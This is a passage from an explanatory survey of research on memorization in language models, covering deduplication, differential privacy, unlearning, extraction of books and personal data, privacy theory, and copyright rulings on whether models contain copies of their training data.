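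Shilov and colleagues also found that nearly 30% of the repeated passages in the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-Neo and Pythia, had at least one further copy that differed by no more than four tokens. Counts of exact copies, including those in the 2022 study, therefore understate how often a model was trained on some of the passages. The problem may grow as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, increasingly act like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

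### Why deduplicated Pythia copied more

The result that conflicts most with the case for deduplication comes from the Pythia family of models. Its developers trained two versions, one on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy. When Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model in 2023, the models trained on the deduplicated copy reproduced more of their training data.

| Model | Share of output tokens in a match | Unique passages found | Estimated total |
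|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Nasr and colleagues blamed coarse deduplication for the small drop in the estimated total. They did not explain the higher rate of copying, which may come from how the developers built the models.

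Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.87 and removed only whole documents. This would miss a licence repeated at the top of thousands of otherwise different code files, which Lee's exact-match tool would have caught. Deduplication shrank the dataset to 207 billion tokens, but the team trained the models on each version of the data for about 300 billion tokens to keep them comparable. The deduplicated models went through their data about one and a half times, so any repeated passages that remained appeared about 50% more often than in a single pass.

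That extra half-pass probably explains at least part of the increase. In Lee's experiment, a second pass raised copying in both deduplicated models, from 0.189% to 0.264% in one and from 0.138% to 0.168% in the other. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) found that the deduplicated Pythia models had memorized slightly less of their training data than the originals, and suggests that the extra training may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. A fairer test would compare the two versions at 207 billion tokens, before the deduplicated data begins to repeat, using the checkpoints that the Pythia developers published from throughout training.

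The same problem affects a more recent test on personal data. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) took 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or telephone number and prompted models with the text just before it. An identifier counted as leaked if it appeared in any of 32 samples but did not appear after an unrelated prompt. The rate rose from 5.6% for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to 16.6% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model leaked 12.8% and the model trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0%, a difference well within chance. The test was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it does not show that deduplication is useless. But a developer who removes only near-identical documents has little reason to assume that the model won't leak email addresses from the rest.

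### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only common remedy that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one record should barely change the result of training. In its simplest form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S)

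A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights at every training step and then adding random noise. (The versions they use in practice also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails.)

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If a passage appears in k records, removing all of them means applying the inequality k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε). When ε is 1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. Carlini and colleagues therefore described differential privacy as ineffective at preventing memorization of highly duplicated text. Differential privacy works better after deduplication than as a substitute for it. In 2022 they also reported that private training was expensive and slow and generally produced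 less useful models.

### Filters and sampling settings

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and block any output that matches the training data. This stops exact copies, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), which Ippolito wrote with Lee and others, argues that it leaves a serious gap. Models often produce near-copies of training passages, which an exact-match filter misses. A looser filter catches more of them but also blocks more legitimate text. Filters are more practical for a short list of known secrets, such as particular account numbers, since the leaks in that study were, as Maricato notes, exact and so easy to detect.

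Changing how text is sampled from the model has much less effect. Maricato measured how much of a document's continuation Pythia 2.8B recovered, and found that the gap between training documents and unseen ones hardly changed across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. Limiting prompt length, which Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2022, makes some passages harder to extract, but 16 tokens of context were enough to produce a clear gap.

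### Forgetting during training

Models can also lose what they have memorized as training continues. Jagielski, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that examples from early in training can become less exposed by the end. Wei and colleagues later tested this with their inserted texts. The finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized texts more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread throughout.

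Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. This takes little effort, but it works only if the developer knows which data is sensitive, and in that case leaving that data out would usually be safer. The method also fails if copies appear later in training.

### Removing personal data

Removing people's information from the training data usually protects those people, but Borkar, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that it can also cause a model to memorize other people's information. A developer who deletes records on request and retrains the model may therefore increase someone else's exposure, and needs to test the new model from scratch.

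Deletion also has to cover paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of each invented biography, without exact copies, and could still recover personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies.

### Unlearning

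Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which Cooper wrote with a large group and Lee as last author, distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. One is to remove information from the model's weights. The other is to suppress outputs so that users do not see the information, even if the weights still contain it.

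Retraining without the data is the clearest way to remove it, but the model may still produce the text. For example, the models that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete many deleted passages, largely because near-copies and fragments had stayed in the data. Suppression is cheaper than retraining and may be all a product needs, but someone who finds a way around it can still get the text.

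Nasr and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in ChatGPT, though no one had tried to make it unlearn anything. They took the 1,000 longest training passages they had extracted from it and prompted it with the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, probably because OpenAI had trained it to answer as an assistant rather than continue text. A closely related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. Anyone who tested only ChatGPT this way would have missed more than 90% of the passages, even though it had already produced all of them.

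## What the measurements mean for privacy and copyright

An extraction test counts a software licence, a telephone number and a page of a novel the same way. In slides for a 2024 talk, Lee said that the methods and definitions of this research generalize from one application to another, but the interpretations do not. The slides list two quotations that a model might memorize, one in which Trump says that tariffs are the greatest and one in which someone called Sally Smith says that Sam is the worst. Repeating the first is harmless, but repeating the second could hurt people who never expected a wider audience.

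Lee has worked on the legal side of the subject through GenLaw. Its first workshop, at a machine-learning conference in July 2023, brought together practitioners and scholars from computer science and law. The organizers published a report on the discussions that November.

### Privacy and the setting of a message

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual ways of protecting training data do not protect privacy in ordinary language. It starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is preserved when information flows only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. The theory describes each flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the conditions on passing it along. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

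In their main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later texts Charlie that Alice is getting a divorce. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on everyone's messages without including information about the divorce.

Removing names and other identifiers does not work, because Bob might have written "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" and Charlie would still know who "she" was. If the developer deletes all of Alice's messages, both of Bob's remain, and the custody question reveals the secret without mentioning divorce. If the developer deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the text to Charlie remains because it is part of a conversation Alice took no part in.

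Differential privacy has a similar problem, because the developer has to decide what counts as one record. A single sentence is too small, since several sentences give away the same secret. If a record is everything Alice wrote, the guarantee means that the model would be nearly the same if she had written nothing, but it could still learn about the divorce from what Bob wrote. The developer could protect a whole group at once, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows, and a secret that many people know can be just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. Deduplication would not have protected that secret either, because emails about the same subject need not share any wording.

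In the Enron emails, which researchers have often used to test extraction, an employee sent his or her wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. The wife did not work for Enron, so measures to protect each employee's own data would not have been designed with her in mind.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text explicitly intended for public use, a much narrower category than text that anyone can find online. Some people post private information about others to harm them, and some publish their own details for a limited purpose, as when a programmer lists a phone number on GitHub as contact information. A model may also preserve posts that people have since deleted. Brown and colleagues consider only one extension promising, which is to fine-tune a model on a user's private messages if only that user will use it.

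Brown and colleagues' case against the existing methods is strong because the methods fail in Alice's example even when they work as designed. Their recommendation to train on text intended for the public is harder to apply. If Bob announces the divorce in a public post, he intends it for the public, but Alice does not. To exclude the post, a developer would have to judge what the people mentioned in it would want, and Brown and colleagues say automated methods cannot make that kind of judgment. They acknowledge that separating out text intended for the public remains difficult.

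Other researchers have since taken up contextual integrity, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that they often misapply it. Only one of the nine papers they reviewed on chatbots and AI agents used the theory's own definition of privacy. The others reduced privacy to preventing leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or complying with the law. Legal compliance is a poor substitute because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

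Part of the criticism also applies to the paper Lee co-wrote with Brown and others, which is not among the nine. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information that breaks an established norm may still be legitimate, depending on who gains, who loses and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. Brown and colleagues want a guarantee that a user's data can never appear outside the context the user originally expected, which is stricter than the theory they cite.

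US privacy law is narrower than either view. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that liability generally comes from disclosing, using or giving access to identifiable information, and that statistical traces in a model's weights are not enough. For example, HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, binds health-care providers, health plans and their business associates. A hospital could violate it by using a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis, but a company ordinarily would not violate it by training a general-purpose model on web text containing the same diagnosis. The argument is harder to apply in Europe, where data-protection law regulates storing personal data as well as disclosing it.

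Stout also argues that memorization is rare, but misreads the evidence. The brief's rate of about 0.1% comes from dividing the 604 memorized examples found in the GPT-2 study by the 600,000 samples the researchers generated. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those samples, so nobody knows how many of the rest contained memorized text.

### Following a novel through the supply chain

Copyright disputes involve much more than a model's outputs. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) divide the "generative-AI supply chain" into eight stages and argue that companies and users make choices with legal consequences throughout. The table applies these stages to an imaginary novel.

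| Stage | What happens to the novel | Who makes the choice | A copyright question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative work | A novelist writes it | The novelist | Which parts are protected expression, and which are only ideas? |
| Data | Someone turns it into a digital file | Whoever digitizes it | Did that person have the right to copy it? |
| Training dataset | A compiler adds the file to a collection of books | The compiler | Did the file come from a lawful source? |
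| Training | A developer trains a model on the collection | The developer | Is training fair use, and is the model a copy of the novel? |
| Fine-tuning | Another company trains the model further | That company | Who is responsible if the new version reproduces the novel? |
| Deployment | A company offers a chatbot or releases the weights | The company | Does releasing the weights distribute the novel? |
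| Generation | A user's prompt produces a passage | The user and the chatbot's operator | Is the passage too similar to the novel, and who is liable? |
| Alignment | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests | The developer | Do safeguards reduce the developer's liability? |

The stages affect one another. How the training dataset was assembled can affect whether an output is fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. What users type can affect whether a developer is liable for their infringement. Lee and colleagues identify the decisions that courts will have to make and the likely consequences of each, but they do not say who should be liable.

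US courts have so far focused mainly on training. In 2025, two federal courts in California held that training language models on books was fair use. A federal court in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of a company that had used Thomson Reuters material to build a competing legal research tool.

The article covers text and images in detail and mentions code, music and video. Lee's own extraction experiments concern text. Carlini, Jamie Hayes and others extracted training images from image generators in a 2023 study, which Lee did not co-write.

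### Whether a model is a copy

In US law, a copy is a physical object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work meets this definition. They define memorization as being able to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a specific piece of training data. The copy is in the model from training onward, whether or not anyone extracts it. They do not claim that every such copy is illegal, since fair use may apply.

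They were responding to the view that any copying happens when a user writes the prompt. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over reproduced articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that toothpick makers must be infringing too, because someone who measured a toothpick in the right units could decode the day's lead article from its length. But the choice of units supplies all the information, so the toothpick would yield an unpublished article just as easily. A model, by contrast, reproduces some of the articles it trained on far more readily than articles that weren't in its training data.

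In a footnote to the 2024 paper on probabilistic extraction, which Lee co-wrote at Google DeepMind, Hayes and colleagues, including Cooper, write that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. This is compatible with Cooper and Grimmelmann's claim, though it seems to contradict it. The footnote describes how a model stores text, while they are concerned with whether someone can get the text back. Similarly, an MP3 file does not hold the same bits as the original recording, but it is still a copy because ordinary software can play the recording from it.

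In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison to argue against treating the model as a copy. They argue that an MP3 counts as a copy because standard software reproduces the work exactly, while an encrypted file whose key nobody has arguably does not, although it holds just as much information. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and prior knowledge. For instance, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages from the book.

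Carlini also urged caution in a March 2025 post titled "What My Privacy Papers (Don't) Have to Say About Copyright and Generative AI". As Haviv and colleagues summarize it, privacy papers focus on personal information, do not describe how models behave on average, and give lower bounds on memorization instead of estimates. But Carlini has also written that when a model outputs a long enough and distinctive enough piece of its training data, the only possible explanation is that the model has stored it.

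Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current US law. Lemley previously represented defendants in several AI copyright lawsuits, including one against Meta over books used to train Llama.

### Testing whole books

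Llama 3.1 70B is a good test of that prediction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 titles from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 books. Every ten characters through each book, they took 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. For two of the books, the table gives the share of the text that fell within at least one predicted 50-token passage with a probability above each threshold. All three models in the table had trained on Books3.

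| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

An average across books would have hidden how unevenly Llama 3.1 70B memorized them. The model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages but nearly all of *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable, even counting passages with an extraction probability as low as 0.1%. The team picked half the books by hand, including many popular ones, so the results for these books can't be used to estimate how much of Books3 the model memorized overall.

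The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% minimum. This is good evidence that the high scores for older books come from memorization, not from the prompts.

Extracting a book with 50-token prompts requires already having at least half of it, so it is an impractical way to pirate one. The team therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, and fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity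 score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

If courts adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a harder case, because about 12.5% of it was extractable with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone who can supply roughly 600 words of the novel before every passage already has the book, so a court might decide that getting it out of the model is not straightforward. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the same results are strong evidence of a copy.

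These differences make it hard for authors to sue as a group over memorization, because each would have to show that the model had memorized their own book. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in one of the lawsuits against Meta.

Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book matters most to companies that release the weights. If they do contain one, every download could count as distributing the book, and users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B 105,029 times from one website in May 2025. A company that keeps its weights private does not distribute them this way. US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly, but they suggest that developers who knowingly increase memorization may deserve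 less protection.

### Rulings and official reports

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music-rights organization, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

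According to Haviv and colleagues, the Munich court relied heavily on computer-science research, while the London court relied on expert witnesses. The evidence also differed. Getty had produced images containing its trademark by imitating the exact wording and structure of its own captions, and the London court recognized this reliance on outside information as a limitation. Song lyrics are probably much easier to extract because so many websites repeat them. Both courts could therefore be right about the models they considered, though they also applied different laws.

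The US Copyright Office concluded in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025 that whether a model's weights can infringe depends on whether the model has retained or memorized substantial protected expression from the work in question. Applying this test requires evidence about particular works, like the results for individual books, rather than an average rate for the whole model. US courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it trained on, but Lemley and Cooper report that none has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized.

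In the most recent of these rulings, on July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while their lawsuit continues. The judge held that storing the articles for training was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law, and that ANI had not shown any memorization in ChatGPT's responses, according to Srivastava in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*.

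This does not settle whether ChatGPT memorized ANI's work. BananaIP, an Indian law firm, explains that ANI's examples came from articles published after the models' training data ended, so they could not show memorization. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* adds that the findings are provisional and that memorization remains an issue for trial. To prove memorization at trial, ANI would need to show ChatGPT reproducing articles old enough to have been in the training data. It could use the newer articles as unseen text for comparison.
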